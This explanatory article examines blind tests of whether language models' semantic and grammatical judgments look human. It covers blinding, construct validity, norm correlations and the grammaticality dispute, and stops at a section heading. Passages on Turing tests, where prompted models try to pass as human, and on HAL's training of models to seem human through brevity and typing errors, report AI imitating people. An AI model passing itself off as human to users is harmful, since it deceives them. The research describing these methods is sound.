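# Psychologists and cognitive scientists as blind judges of how human-like language model judgments are

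## What a blind test of a model's judgments involves

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Researchers can ask it the same questions that psychologists ask human volunteers, such as how related two words are or whether an odd phrase makes sense. In a blind test, they mix the model's answers with people's answers, hide the source of each, and ask judges how human the answers look. Psychologists and cognitive scientists seem natural judges because they study how people answer such questions. No published study appears to have run exactly this test with them. The available evidence comes from related experiments, many of which used members of the public as judges, or conversations and moral dilemmas as material.

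In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) uses "language model" only for neural networks trained solely to predict strings of characters, words or sentences. A *large* language model is one trained on a very large amount of text. ChatGPT and similar products combine such a model with other software, and Rapaport usually uses the same name for the model and the product.

### Questions about meaning, and two ways to put them to a model

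A semantic judgment is an answer that depends on what words or sentences mean. Volunteers make semantic judgments when they rate how related "beach" and "summer" are from 1 to 7, decide whether "cake apple" makes sense as a single idea, or write down the first word that "beach" brings to mind (a task psychologists call free association). The only standard for these answers is what people say, because the questions have no correct answer in the way a sum does.

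Riccardi and Desai (2023), in *The Two Word Test*, built a test from 1,768 pairs of nouns, such as "cake apple". The pairs came from an earlier study in which 150 people had rated phrases from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). The instructions gave "goat sky" as an example of a 0, "fox mask" as a 2 and "computer programmer" as a 4.

The obvious way to get such a rating from a model is to prompt it, which means typing in the question and taking the reply as the answer. Riccardi and Desai did this with the April 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard, and found that the wording affected the ratings. When given the same instructions as the human volunteers, the models rarely gave ratings of 1 or 3, the two ratings without examples in the instructions. Riccardi and Desai then added "knife army" as an example of a 1 and "soap bubble" as an example of a 3.

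The other way skips the question and reads the model's probabilities directly. For a string of words, the model supplies a probability for each word given the words before it, and the product is the probability of the whole string:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

An experimenter can check how much more likely "summer" becomes when "beach" appears earlier in the sentence, or whether "cake apple" gets a lower probability than "apple cake". For free association, the experimenter can list the most likely words after "beach makes me think of". The experimenter has to interpret these probabilities with some care, because common words get high probabilities in almost any context.

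Prompting a model for a judgment and measuring the probabilities it assigns to text can give different results. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on questions about linguistic knowledge and found that the prompted answers were generally worse. The methods agreed less the further a prompt departed from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a bad answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They also pointed out that companies limit outsiders' access to the probabilities when they offer their models only through closed interfaces.

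A blind test has to use prompting, because judges need answers they can read and people have no table of probabilities to compare with the model's. Hu and Levy's caveat therefore applies. If the model's ratings look strange to a judge, the cause may be how the model handles a rating scale, and the ratings may understate its grasp of the phrases.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose experimenters want to know whether a model's ratings of two-word phrases look human. They begin by choosing the phrases, say forty, before seeing any answers. Otherwise they could pick phrases on which the model happens to do well or badly.

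The experimenters then ask people from a stated population (the comparison sample) to rate all forty phrases and explain a few of their ratings in a sentence. The model gets the same instructions. Chat programs usually pick each next word at random, weighted by probability, so the same model can answer differently on each run, and the experimenters need to record the exact version and settings. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of whether people and models can tell human answers from those of GPT-4 and GPT-5, reports this kind of detail for the models it used as judges. One was "gpt-4-0613", run at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how often unlikely words come up.

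Each sheet given to a judge should hold the answers of one person or one run of the model. An average over fifty people would contain ratings such as 0.4, which nobody gave. It makes more sense to include all forty ratings and the explanations than a single rating, from which a judge could learn almost nothing.

Next the experimenters remove names, time stamps, differences in layout and anything else besides the answers themselves that could identify the source. Identifying clues are harder to remove from written explanations. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected justifications for moral choices from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family, then showed them to new participants. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" influenced what those participants believed about the source. Correcting the typing errors would hide a clue but also change what a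 person wrote, so the experimenters have to decide beforehand whether it is worse to leave the clue or alter the text.

Next, someone who will have no contact with the judges gives each sheet a random code, shuffles the sheets, and locks away the list that links codes to sources. No one who supplied answers should serve as a judge. *Beyond pass or fail* drew the human answers for its GPT-5 comparison from the Strange Stories test, and it excluded anyone who had taken that test from judging.

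Every judge reads the sheets in a fresh random order and records a verdict on each. The verdict may be a guess at the source or a rating of how human the sheet looks. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby faced this choice in the 1970s when he tested a program on fellow psychiatrists. The keeper of the list opens it only after all the verdicts are in and the analysts have written down how they will treat the data. The analysts can then work out how often the judges guessed right, or compare the ratings of the people's sheets with those of the model's.

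### Who is blind, and to what

The vocabulary of blinding comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the treatments from people it might influence. It credits Benjamin Franklin with the first use of blinding in an experiment. Franklin showed that mesmerism, a popular healing technique of the time, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it.

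In a single-blind trial, one party, typically the patients, does not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. In a double-blind trial, two parties do not know, typically the patients and the staff who treat or assess them. These roles correspond roughly to the roles in a test of model judgments.

| Role in a drug trial | Nearest role in a test of judgments | What this person should not know |
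|---|---|---|
| Patient | The person or model that answers | Possibly the purpose of the test |
| Carer or data collector | Staff who send out sheets and take in verdicts | Which source produced which sheet |
| Outcome assessor | Judge | Which source produced which sheet |
| Statistician | Analyst | What the codes stand for, until the analysis plan is final |
| Keeper of the allocation list | Keeper of the code list | Nothing; this person knows, and stays away from the judges |

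The most useful meaning of "double-blind" here is that neither the judges nor the staff who deal with them and score their verdicts know the source of any answer. The case for blinding the judges is strong. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* stresses blinding above all for outcomes that involve subjective assessment, as the human-likeness of an answer surely does. Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with judgments they *believed* to be a machine's, whatever the true source. A psychologist who knew which answers were the model's could easily mark them down in the same way.

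Blinding the staff guards against subtler bias. An assistant who knows the sources can accidentally reveal them in an email. An analyst who knows them can find reasons to drop the one judge who spoils the result, much as the CONSORT commentary warns that unblinded analysts may remove patients or select favourable time points. Before blinding begins, trials also hide the next assignment from whoever enrols patients (allocation concealment). The parallel step here is discarding unusable answers. If the person doing this can see the sources, they may discard the model's oddest answers before any judge reads them.

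Readers can't tell from the word "double-blind" alone which of these precautions the experimenters took. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, counted eleven groups in a medical trial that could be blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. They cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups as the meaning of the term. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, trial authors reported 15 working definitions, and each typically thought their own was the most common.

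One difference that matters a good deal for tests of models is that medical authors often count the participants among the blind parties. The only substitute for "double-blind" that Lang and Stroup found in the literature was "subject- and assessor-blind". An author who uses the term this way could call a test double-blind because the people who answered did not know they would be compared with a machine, regardless of what the staff knew. Withholding this from them is a worthwhile precaution, since it keeps them from exaggerating how human they sound, but it does not stop a staff member from tipping off a judge. Lang and Stroup's remedy is a "Who Knew" table, which states for each group what information was withheld, how it was withheld, and whether the group remained unaware of it.

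Judges can also be kept unaware that a model is involved at all. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* describes an experiment in which American adults compared ten pairs of moral evaluations, each with one by a person and one by a model. They first said which responder seemed more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, assuming that people had written both. The experimenters mentioned a computer only afterwards, when they asked which passage came from it. Preconceptions about machines therefore could not affect the first set of answers, as they can when a test asks for the source outright.

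### How Turing's imitation game differs

The best-known relative of these tests is a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The players are a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. A tries to mislead the interrogator, while B tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then replaced A with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before.

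Like the judge of the forty ratings, the interrogator in Turing's imitation game doesn't know which source gave an answer, but here the sources are trying to win the game. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like" and let the judge ask anything.

Modern versions keep this feature. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes a game in which a person and a machine both try to persuade the interrogator, by text, that they are the real human. In the later journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the main models tested were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and even the most basic prompt began by telling the model it was about to take part in a Turing test. Jones, one of the experimenters, called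 the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports a version that also gave the human players a stake in the result, paying a bonus to both the interrogator and the human respondent when the interrogator correctly told the human from the machine.

A machine's score in Turing's game thus depends on both how closely its ordinary answers resemble people's and how well it can pretend to be a person. A blind test of plain answers is meant to measure only the resemblance, as long as the prompt asks for ratings and does not tell the model to pass for a person. Unlike Turing's interrogator, though, a judge with a sheet of forty ratings cannot ask another question when an answer seems suspicious.

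### Why ask specialists, and why their knowledge may not suffice

Judges have so little evidence to work with that it would help if they knew what large sets of human answers look like. Researchers who collect ratings and word associations ought to know how much volunteers disagree, which phrases divide them, and how bored participants answer towards the end of a session. This could matter because, as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) points out, a model may match people's average performance on a task and still be distinguishable from them, for example by making different mistakes.

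Knowing how people answer is only half of what the job requires. Suppose that half the answers come from people and half from a model. The probability that a particular answer *a* came from the model is then

P(model | a) = P(a | model) / [P(a | model) + P(a | person)]

and expertise in human psychology supplies only P(a | person). Take a word association that 40% of people give and that a certain model gives every time (the numbers are invented). A specialist would find the answer perfectly normal. Yet the probability that it came from the model is 1 / 1.4, or about 71%.

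The ratings in Riccardi and Desai show the same difficulty with real models. GPT-3.5 rated "cake apple" as more meaningful than over 95% of people would be expected to, while GPT-4 and Bard stayed within the normal human range. Only Bard fell outside that range on "dog sled", which it rated too low. A psychologist who knew the human ratings could have picked out GPT-3.5 on the first phrase and Bard on the second, but would have had no grounds for suspecting GPT-4 on either. All three systems date from spring 2023, so a judge who had learned their rating patterns might well be misled about a current model.

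Rapaport quotes Turing's 1952 condition that the members of the jury "should not be expert about machines", which most psychologists would satisfy. Rapaport separates expertise about computers from expertise about intelligence, and contrasts an ordinary person in friendly conversation with an AI expert who probes aggressively and can notice what is missing. A psychologist reading finished answers fits neither description very well. Experimenters could show the psychologists labelled examples of model answers beforehand, but success might then come more from the training than from what they already knew about people. If they failed, the result might reveal little more than how competent they are, as the AI researcher Roger Schank, whom Rapaport also quotes, says of experts who cannot tell imitations from the real thing.

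## What "human-like" can mean as something to measure

A model's ratings of forty phrases can resemble people's in one respect and differ in another. Its average rating of each phrase might match the human average, while its answers vary much less from run to run than people's do from person to person. Anyone who calls a model's judgments human-like therefore has to specify in what sense, and blind judges are of little use for assessing some of these senses.

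### Five senses of the word

| Sense | What the experimenter compares | Can a judge see it on one sheet of answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Same average answer | The model's mean rating of each phrase and people's mean | Partly, because very unusual ratings stand out |
| Same spread | How much the model's answers vary and how much people's do | No, it takes many sheets |
| Same errors and uncertainty | Where the model slips or wavers and where people do | Partly |
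| Same internal process | How the model arrives at an answer and how people do | No |
| Seeming human | Judges' impressions of the model's answers and of people's | Yes |

Of the five senses of "human-like", only perceived human-likeness, or seeming human, depends on the observer. The other four describe the model and the people who answered.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish some of these senses using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. He proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns how it is physically built. When a person or a model rates "cake apple", the computational level covers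 the task of rating how much sense the two nouns make together. At the algorithmic level, a person might try to picture a cake in the shape of an apple, while a model might rely on how often such words appear near each other. The implementational level covers the neurons or computer chips that carry out these steps.

A machine can be human-like at one of these levels without being so at the others. Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by behaviour, which they place closest to Marr's computational level. In their sense, a model is human-like if it gives similar answers to people's, with similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar variety of answers across a population, however it produces them. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuine cognitive processing. A blind test cannot show whether a model has such processing,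 because the judges see only its answers.

Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-like from *human-level*. A human-level system matches or exceeds people's accuracy, by any means. A system that makes the mistakes people make may be more human-like than one that makes none. *Language models and psychological sciences* gives the example that about 20% of people believe 400 is more even than 798, so a model that never makes this mistake is more accurate than people but less like them. According to the same paper, the right standard depends on the purpose. Someone building an assistant wants no errors, while someone using a model to study human thinking may learn as much from its errors as from its accuracy.

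### One right answer as the human standard

Many tests of AI systems come with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. Ying and colleagues checked how well people agree with such keys. They drew 30 items at random from each of nine published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. They collected 2,685 responses from 117 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered by moving a slider between 0 and 100 instead of picking an option, then rated their confidence on another scale.

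People agreed with the "correct" answer 69.7% of the time, averaged over the nine benchmarks. Agreement reached 88% on simple ethical questions and fell to 45% on "social support", where the task is to say whether a remark is supportive. The answer key labels one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", as unsupportive. People gave it a mean rating of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of answers from the mean) of 21.6.

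The 45% figure is low but above chance, not below it as Ying and colleagues state. They put chance at 50%, but according to an appendix to the preprint, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), they sorted the slider positions for this task into unsupportive, neutral and supportive bands. Random answers spread evenly over three bands would agree with the key about a third of the time. The samples per item were also small. The appendix lists 120 responses for the ambiguous stories, or about 4 people per story, which is too few to show how opinion on a story divides. It lists 660 responses for dark humour, or about 22 people per item.

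Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who uses an answer key as the human standard. A model that agreed with the key on every item would score above human level but disagree with nearly a third of people's answers. Another model might score exactly at human level, agreeing with the key 69.7% of the time, but get the items wrong that people find easy. Neither model would be human-like, which would only show up in an item-by-item comparison with people's answers.

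If an experimenter treats the most common rating of a phrase as the correct answer, everyone in the minority is counted as not human-like. Some of these minorities are large and confident. Asked whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic, participants split towards opposite ends of the scale. Ying and colleagues compare such cases to The Dress, a photograph of a dress whose colours people see in two different ways, with hardly anyone in doubt. A model that answered 50 out of 100 with low confidence would resemble nobody in such a group, even though its rating would be close to the group's average.

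Ying and colleagues point out, though, that a wide spread of answers may come from people understanding a badly worded question differently, rather than from how they think. Failing to reproduce that kind of spread would be only weak evidence that a model's judgments are not human-like.

### Which people are the standard

When people disagree, they often split by group. "Hen party" is the British name for a party for a woman who is about to marry. In a hypothetical example, 50 British and 50 American volunteers rate the phrase from 0 to 4, and a model rates it in 100 separate runs.

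| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British volunteers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 3.90 |
| American volunteers | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All volunteers | 15 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 2.45 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2.45 |

The model's mean equals the volunteers' mean, but the standard deviations are 0.50 for the model and 1.56 for the volunteers. Every answer from the model is a 2 or a 3, and only 20 of the 100 people gave either. The means also match only because the experimenters recruited in both Britain and America. The model's mean is 1.45 points from each country's mean, so it would have been that far off if they had recruited in only one. A measure that compares whole distributions would show the difference between the model's answers and the volunteers'. A judge with a single sheet would probably not notice it, since a person could also answer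 2 or 3.

Something like this has happened with real data. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT reproduced Americans' average political attitudes but with too little variance, and that some relationships between variables ran in the opposite direction from those in the human data. Lin (2027) describes this work in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, and adds that models tend to match human data best for populations that are well represented in the training text.

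Adding random variation to the model's answers would not solve the problem. Ying and colleagues argue that a model simulating one person should be as consistent as that person, and that the population's spread should come from simulating many such people. A volunteer who knows "hen party" probably also knows "stag night". A model that drew each rating independently, in the same proportions as the volunteers, could match the spread on both phrases and still produce sheets that rate one as familiar and the other as nonsense. A specialist who reads whole sheets might notice this mismatch, which a phrase-by-phrase comparison would miss.

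The language of the test matters too. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT's accuracy on a word-frequency task was about 94% in Russian, 71% in Hebrew and 59% in English. Gemini, by contrast, scored 100% in Hebrew, 95% in English and 70% in Russian. These scores measure accuracy, but when accuracy varies this much across languages, resemblance to people probably varies too. A finding about English ratings from English speakers should state both that the ratings are in English and that they come from English speakers.

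Age and expertise presumably affect people's judgments too. "Tablet" may make one generation think of a pill and another think of a computer, and a linguist who rates odd phrases for a living may not answer like a first-time volunteer. The judges also base their sense of what is human-like on the people who took part in their own studies. If those people were mostly students and the comparison sample is mostly over sixty, a psychologist could easily mistake real people for machines.

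### What would justify reading a score as human-likeness

Psychologists often measure attributes they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, which they call constructs. Lin defines construct validity as the accumulated evidence that supports interpreting a score as an indicator of the construct. Because validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score, a questionnaire that provides good evidence of anxiety in adults does not necessarily provide evidence of anything similar in a language model.

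A blind test involves two such interpretations: that the model's ratings are judgments of how much sense a phrase makes, and that the judges' verdicts measure how human-like those ratings are.

Both need reliability first, meaning that repeating the measurement gives roughly the same result. A measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to about 0.63. Language models can be unreliable in ways people are not. Lin cites a 2025 finding by Oh and Demberg that many of the moral preferences of GPT models reversed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". If relabeling the scale could do the same to phrase ratings, the judges' verdict on a sheet would depend on the scale's labels.

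Lin then describes five kinds of evidence that psychologists use to support an interpretation. *Content* evidence concerns whether the questions cover the construct. Forty noun pairs may support a claim about noun pairs, but not a claim that a model's word associations or readings of metaphor are human-like.

Evidence about *response processes* concerns how the judges and the model arrive at their answers. The judges should base their verdicts on the ratings and the reasoning, and an experimenter can check this to some extent by asking them what they noticed. If most of them mention typing errors, their verdicts don't measure how human-like the model's judgments are. The phrases and their published ratings may also have been in the model's training text, in which case the model may be reproducing those ratings instead of judging the phrases.

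*Internal structure* concerns whether the parts of a test relate to one another as theory predicts. A judge's verdict on the first twenty ratings of a sheet should agree fairly well with the verdict on the last twenty. Lin reports that models often fail this check in personality research, because the questions that cluster together in people's answers do not cluster the same way in models' answers.

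The strongest evidence that a blind test measures human-likeness would probably be its *relations to other variables*. Judges should label a sheet human more often when its ratings are numerically closer to the human data. Experimenters could also include sheets of random numbers, or a model's ratings with the scale reversed. If judges rated those as highly as real people's sheets, they would not be measuring human-likeness in any useful sense.

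The last consideration is the *consequences* of using the score. A laboratory might treat a good result as grounds for replacing volunteers with the model. If the judges saw one sheet at a time, their verdicts would not have shown that the model's answers lack the spread of human answers, and the laboratory's later studies would have the same defect.

Even with all this evidence for people, the same test may measure something different in a model. Lin calls the main reason mechanistic substitution, meaning that the model reaches its answer by a process other than the one the test assumes. Suppose people rate a phrase by trying to imagine what it could refer to, and a model rates it by how often such words occur together. The two methods would agree on "computer programmer" and on "goat sky". They could disagree on a phrase like "penguin umbrella", which few people have written but anyone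 can understand. A test without such phrases would not distinguish the two methods.

Psychologists comparing groups require *measurement invariance*, which means measuring the same construct in the same way in each group (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) makes this a condition for comparing people's average scores with a model's. In a rating task, the step from 1 to 2 must reflect the same change in the underlying judgment for people and the model. Riccardi and Desai's models rarely used 1 and 3 at first, which is a reason to doubt that it always does.

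If the claim is that a model understands phrases as people do, its odd use of the scale distorts the measurement, but if the claim is only that its answers look like people's, the odd use is part of what the judges should be picking up. Lin ranks claims by ambition, from using a model as a research tool, through describing its behaviour and simulating a human population, to modelling human cognition. Blind verdicts on finished answers could help support a claim about simulation, but they would not be enough on their own, because Lin's workflow requires a simulator to reproduce the average, variance and correlations of the human data. A claim about cognition needs evidence from inside the model.

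### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

Two groups of researchers started from the same 80 English sentences and drew opposite conclusions about whether language models are human-like. The sentences test grammar more than meaning, but much the same disagreement would arise over phrase ratings.

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested judgments of eight grammatical phenomena, using five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English. They asked 80 native speakers the same question, with ten people assigned to each phenomenon. These participants also saw each sentence ten times and answered by pressing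 one of two keys.

Dentella and colleagues reasoned that a human-like command of grammar should produce judgments that are correct and stay the same when the question is repeated. The language models they tested did not meet this standard. They were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered yes to about three questions in four, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Of a model's ten answers to each sentence, an average of 1.84 differed from its more common answer. People were far more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, but the difference on the grammatical ones was not statistically significant. People's answers also became more consistent with repetition.

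In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues objected that a model may distinguish good sentences from bad ones without being able to answer questions about grammar. For each sentence, they wrote another that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked which of the two got the higher probability. The GPT-3 models now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. People were below chance on those as well, at 47.1%.

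Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people sentence by sentence, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, which is higher for less likely sentences. People tended to accept a sentence less often the more surprising it was relative to its counterpart, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two versions of GPT-3.

They then questioned how Dentella and colleagues had classed the sentences. Among the people in the original experiment, 43% had accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which were classed as ungrammatical. Another group had accepted all the sentences that use "themselves" for one person. Dentella and colleagues attributed people's errors to things like tiredness and wrong key presses, along with some variation between speakers, while Hu and colleagues attributed them mostly to real differences in what speakers find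 acceptable. Finally, Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction as people, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both versions of GPT-3 stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original experiment, scored higher than people. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models' grammatical abilities were strong and human-like.

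The original team replied twice. In the shorter reply, *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had replaced a judgment about one sentence with a comparison of two. People can say whether a single sentence is grammatical. If probability carries the same information, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off Leivada and colleagues could find classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly for the two versions of GPT-3.

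Both results can come from the same probabilities. In an invented example, a short grammatical sentence has a surprisal of 25 and its ungrammatical counterpart 30, while a long grammatical sentence has 90 and its counterpart 97. The model gets both pairs right, but no cut-off sorts all four sentences correctly, because the long grammatical sentence has a much higher surprisal than the short ungrammatical one. Length is not the whole explanation, since accuracy was slightly lower when the team divided surprisal by the number of words. Rare words also raise surprisal, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. The failure of the cut-off therefore shows that raw probability is a poor substitute for a judgment, but it is much weaker evidence that the models cannot detect the grammatical errors.

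In their longer reply, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) repeated the analysis with 13 other models and got between 55% and 61%. They also addressed the definition of "human-like", arguing that if GPT-4 outperforms people, that counts against calling it human-like. Hu and colleagues had treated the same result as part of the case in favour.

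Some of the disagreement is about facts that anyone can check. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as the answer C. When Leivada and colleagues marked such replies as wrong, people were more accurate than either version of GPT-3. Leivada and colleagues accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, but suspected that this might be partly because the sentences were online by then.

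Most of what remains depends on what "human-like" means. Dentella and colleagues took it to mean giving correct and stable judgments on request, which is closer to what Ying and colleagues call human-level. Hu and colleagues tested whether models are sensitive to the same grammatical contrasts as people, whatever the models say when asked. Ying and colleagues' behavioural definition would require comparing how often the model and people accept each sentence when asked, and neither the accuracy scores nor the minimal pairs quite do this. A model that rejected "Gary still perhaps drives to work" every time would be scored as fully correct on that sentence, yet it would be unlike a population in which 43% accept it. The correlations in Hu and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, but they compare the models' probabilities with people's answers, and Hu and Levy had shown that a model's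 probabilities and its answers can disagree.

In a blind test, judges would see something closer to the answers that Dentella and colleagues collected. The change in the yes bias is a warning, because a line of instructions could have made the same models look more or less human to a judge. The dispute covers only old models, GPT-3 and its immediate successors, so the figures don't describe the systems of late 2026.

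### When training raises perceived human-likeness

If human-likeness means seeming human, a developer can train for it directly. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, did so in January 2026. They began with transcripts from 557 Turing test games, each of which paired a conversation with a person and a conversation with a model. They had GPT-5 guess which was which and give reasons, then boiled down 2,735 reasons to 32 statements about conversational style, of which they kept the 16 most informative. GPT-5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every statement, and a simple statistical model combined the ratings into one number:

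score = W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + … + W₁₆A₁₆ + b

Here each A is a statement's rating, each W is that statement's weight, and b is a constant. Hasan and colleagues chose the weights that best separated people from models in the transcripts. The largest weight, 1.37, was for keeping replies brief and casual. Small typing errors and uneven punctuation had a weight of 0.71, and lowercase texting style had 0.47. Natural, idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73, so more of it made a conversation score as less human.

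Hasan and colleagues tested the score on 146 conversations from a separate study of cancer care, half with a person in the patient's role and half with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A randomly chosen conversation with a person scored higher than a randomly chosen conversation with the model about 91% of the time.

They then used the score as a training signal. They generated 12,600 conversations with simulated patients, paired higher-scoring with lower-scoring ones, and trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. To test the effect on one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, they asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two simulated patients side by side, and say which seemed more human. Across 326 comparisons, the win rates were 61.78% for the trained model, 53.62% for the untrained version, and 34.29% for GPT-4o-mini.

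These win rates give partial credit for a tie or a hesitant preference, and no human patient took part, so 61.78% does not mean that the model passed for a person that often. Each of the first two figures also comes from just over 200 comparisons, so chance could shift it by about three points. But the direction of the results fits the criteria the judges gave afterwards. Of the 55 who explained their criteria, 22 mentioned brevity and 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality.

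On several of the style statements, including the one about brevity, the model's conversations became more alike after training. Hasan and colleagues do not compare the variation among these conversations with the variation among real patients, but training could plausibly make a model seem more human while moving it further from the variety of human answers. Experimenters running Turing tests have found that a prompt giving the model a persona can also change how human it seems, without any training.

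Ratings of human-likeness may also capture more than a researcher intends. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. They had planned to measure empathy and human-like qualities separately, but the answers correlated so closely that they merged the two into a single factor. A judge rating how human a written explanation seems may therefore be reporting partly how warm it is. British and American users also responded more positively to the combined factor than users in continental Europe did.

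All this makes perceived human-likeness a weaker measure of anything beyond itself. A brief, casual reply used to be some evidence that a person had written it. Once developers train models to write that way, such a reply loses most of its value as evidence, even if the models judge meaning the same way as before. In the forty-phrase test, this problem mainly affects the written explanations, since a rating of 3 on its own has no typing errors or tone.

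A developer could also raise a model's measured resemblance to human ratings by training it on published norms. But experimenters can write new phrases and collect new ratings, and if the model still matches people on those, it has become more like them in that respect. A casual style carries over to new phrases just as easily, but a model can adopt one without any change in its ratings.

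## Comparing human and model judgments without a judge

Experimenters can compare a model's ratings with people's ratings by arithmetic, without asking anyone how human-like the model's ratings seem. The comparison takes little effort, other researchers can repeat it exactly, and typing errors or a chatty tone cannot affect it. A panel of psychologists is worth convening only if it notices something that these calculations miss.

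### Correlation with norms

Psychologists ask many people to rate words or phrases and publish the average ratings, which are called norms. To compare a model with these norms, an experimenter has the model rate the same items and computes the correlation between its ratings and the norms. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

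Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, compared model ratings with human norms for 390 English words on 11 scales, including concreteness, humour and valence (how positive or negative a word is). GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 each rated every word ten times, in a new random order each time. For the three newer models, about half of the correlations between their average ratings and the norms were above 0.9. Kello and colleagues also checked whether the models' ratings varied most on the words that people disagree about. The correlations between model variation and human disagreement were much weaker, between about 0 and 0.5.

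A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's and still be very different from them. Suppose people's average ratings of four phrases are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and a model's are 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.8. The correlation is 1, yet the model rates nonsense and plain English as almost equally meaningful. An experimenter can catch this by also reporting how far the model's ratings are from people's on average.

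A low correlation can mislead too, because the fault may lie with the norms. If only a few people rated each phrase, the averages depend a good deal on who happened to take part, and no model can predict that. The noise ceiling is the correlation that even a perfect model would reach, given this element of chance. To estimate it, experimenters split the raters into two random halves, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages (split-half reliability). Each half has only half the raters, so its averages are noisier than the published ones. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

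R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of averages over some number of raters, and R is the reliability of averages over k times as many.

Suppose 20 people rate the forty phrases of the imagined test, and the average ratings from the two halves of the group correlate at 0.80. With k = 2, the reliability of the full averages is 1.60 / 1.80, or about 0.89. The ceiling is the square root of this, about 0.94. A model whose ratings correlate at 0.85 with the norms has therefore reached about 90% of the ceiling.

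With k = 1/20, the same formula gives the reliability of one person's ratings, about 0.29. A typical person's ratings would therefore correlate at only about 0.5 with the averages of 20 other people (the square root of 0.29 × 0.89). The model tracks the average far better than a typical person does. This helps researchers who want norms for new phrases, but if "human-like" means resembling an individual, the model's ratings are too close to the average.

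All this assumes that raters differ only by chance. If half the raters are British and half American, splitting them at random will put similar numbers of each nationality in both groups, and the two groups' average ratings of "hen party" will agree well. The reliability will look high even though the average describes neither the British nor the American raters.

### What the correlations look like for metaphors

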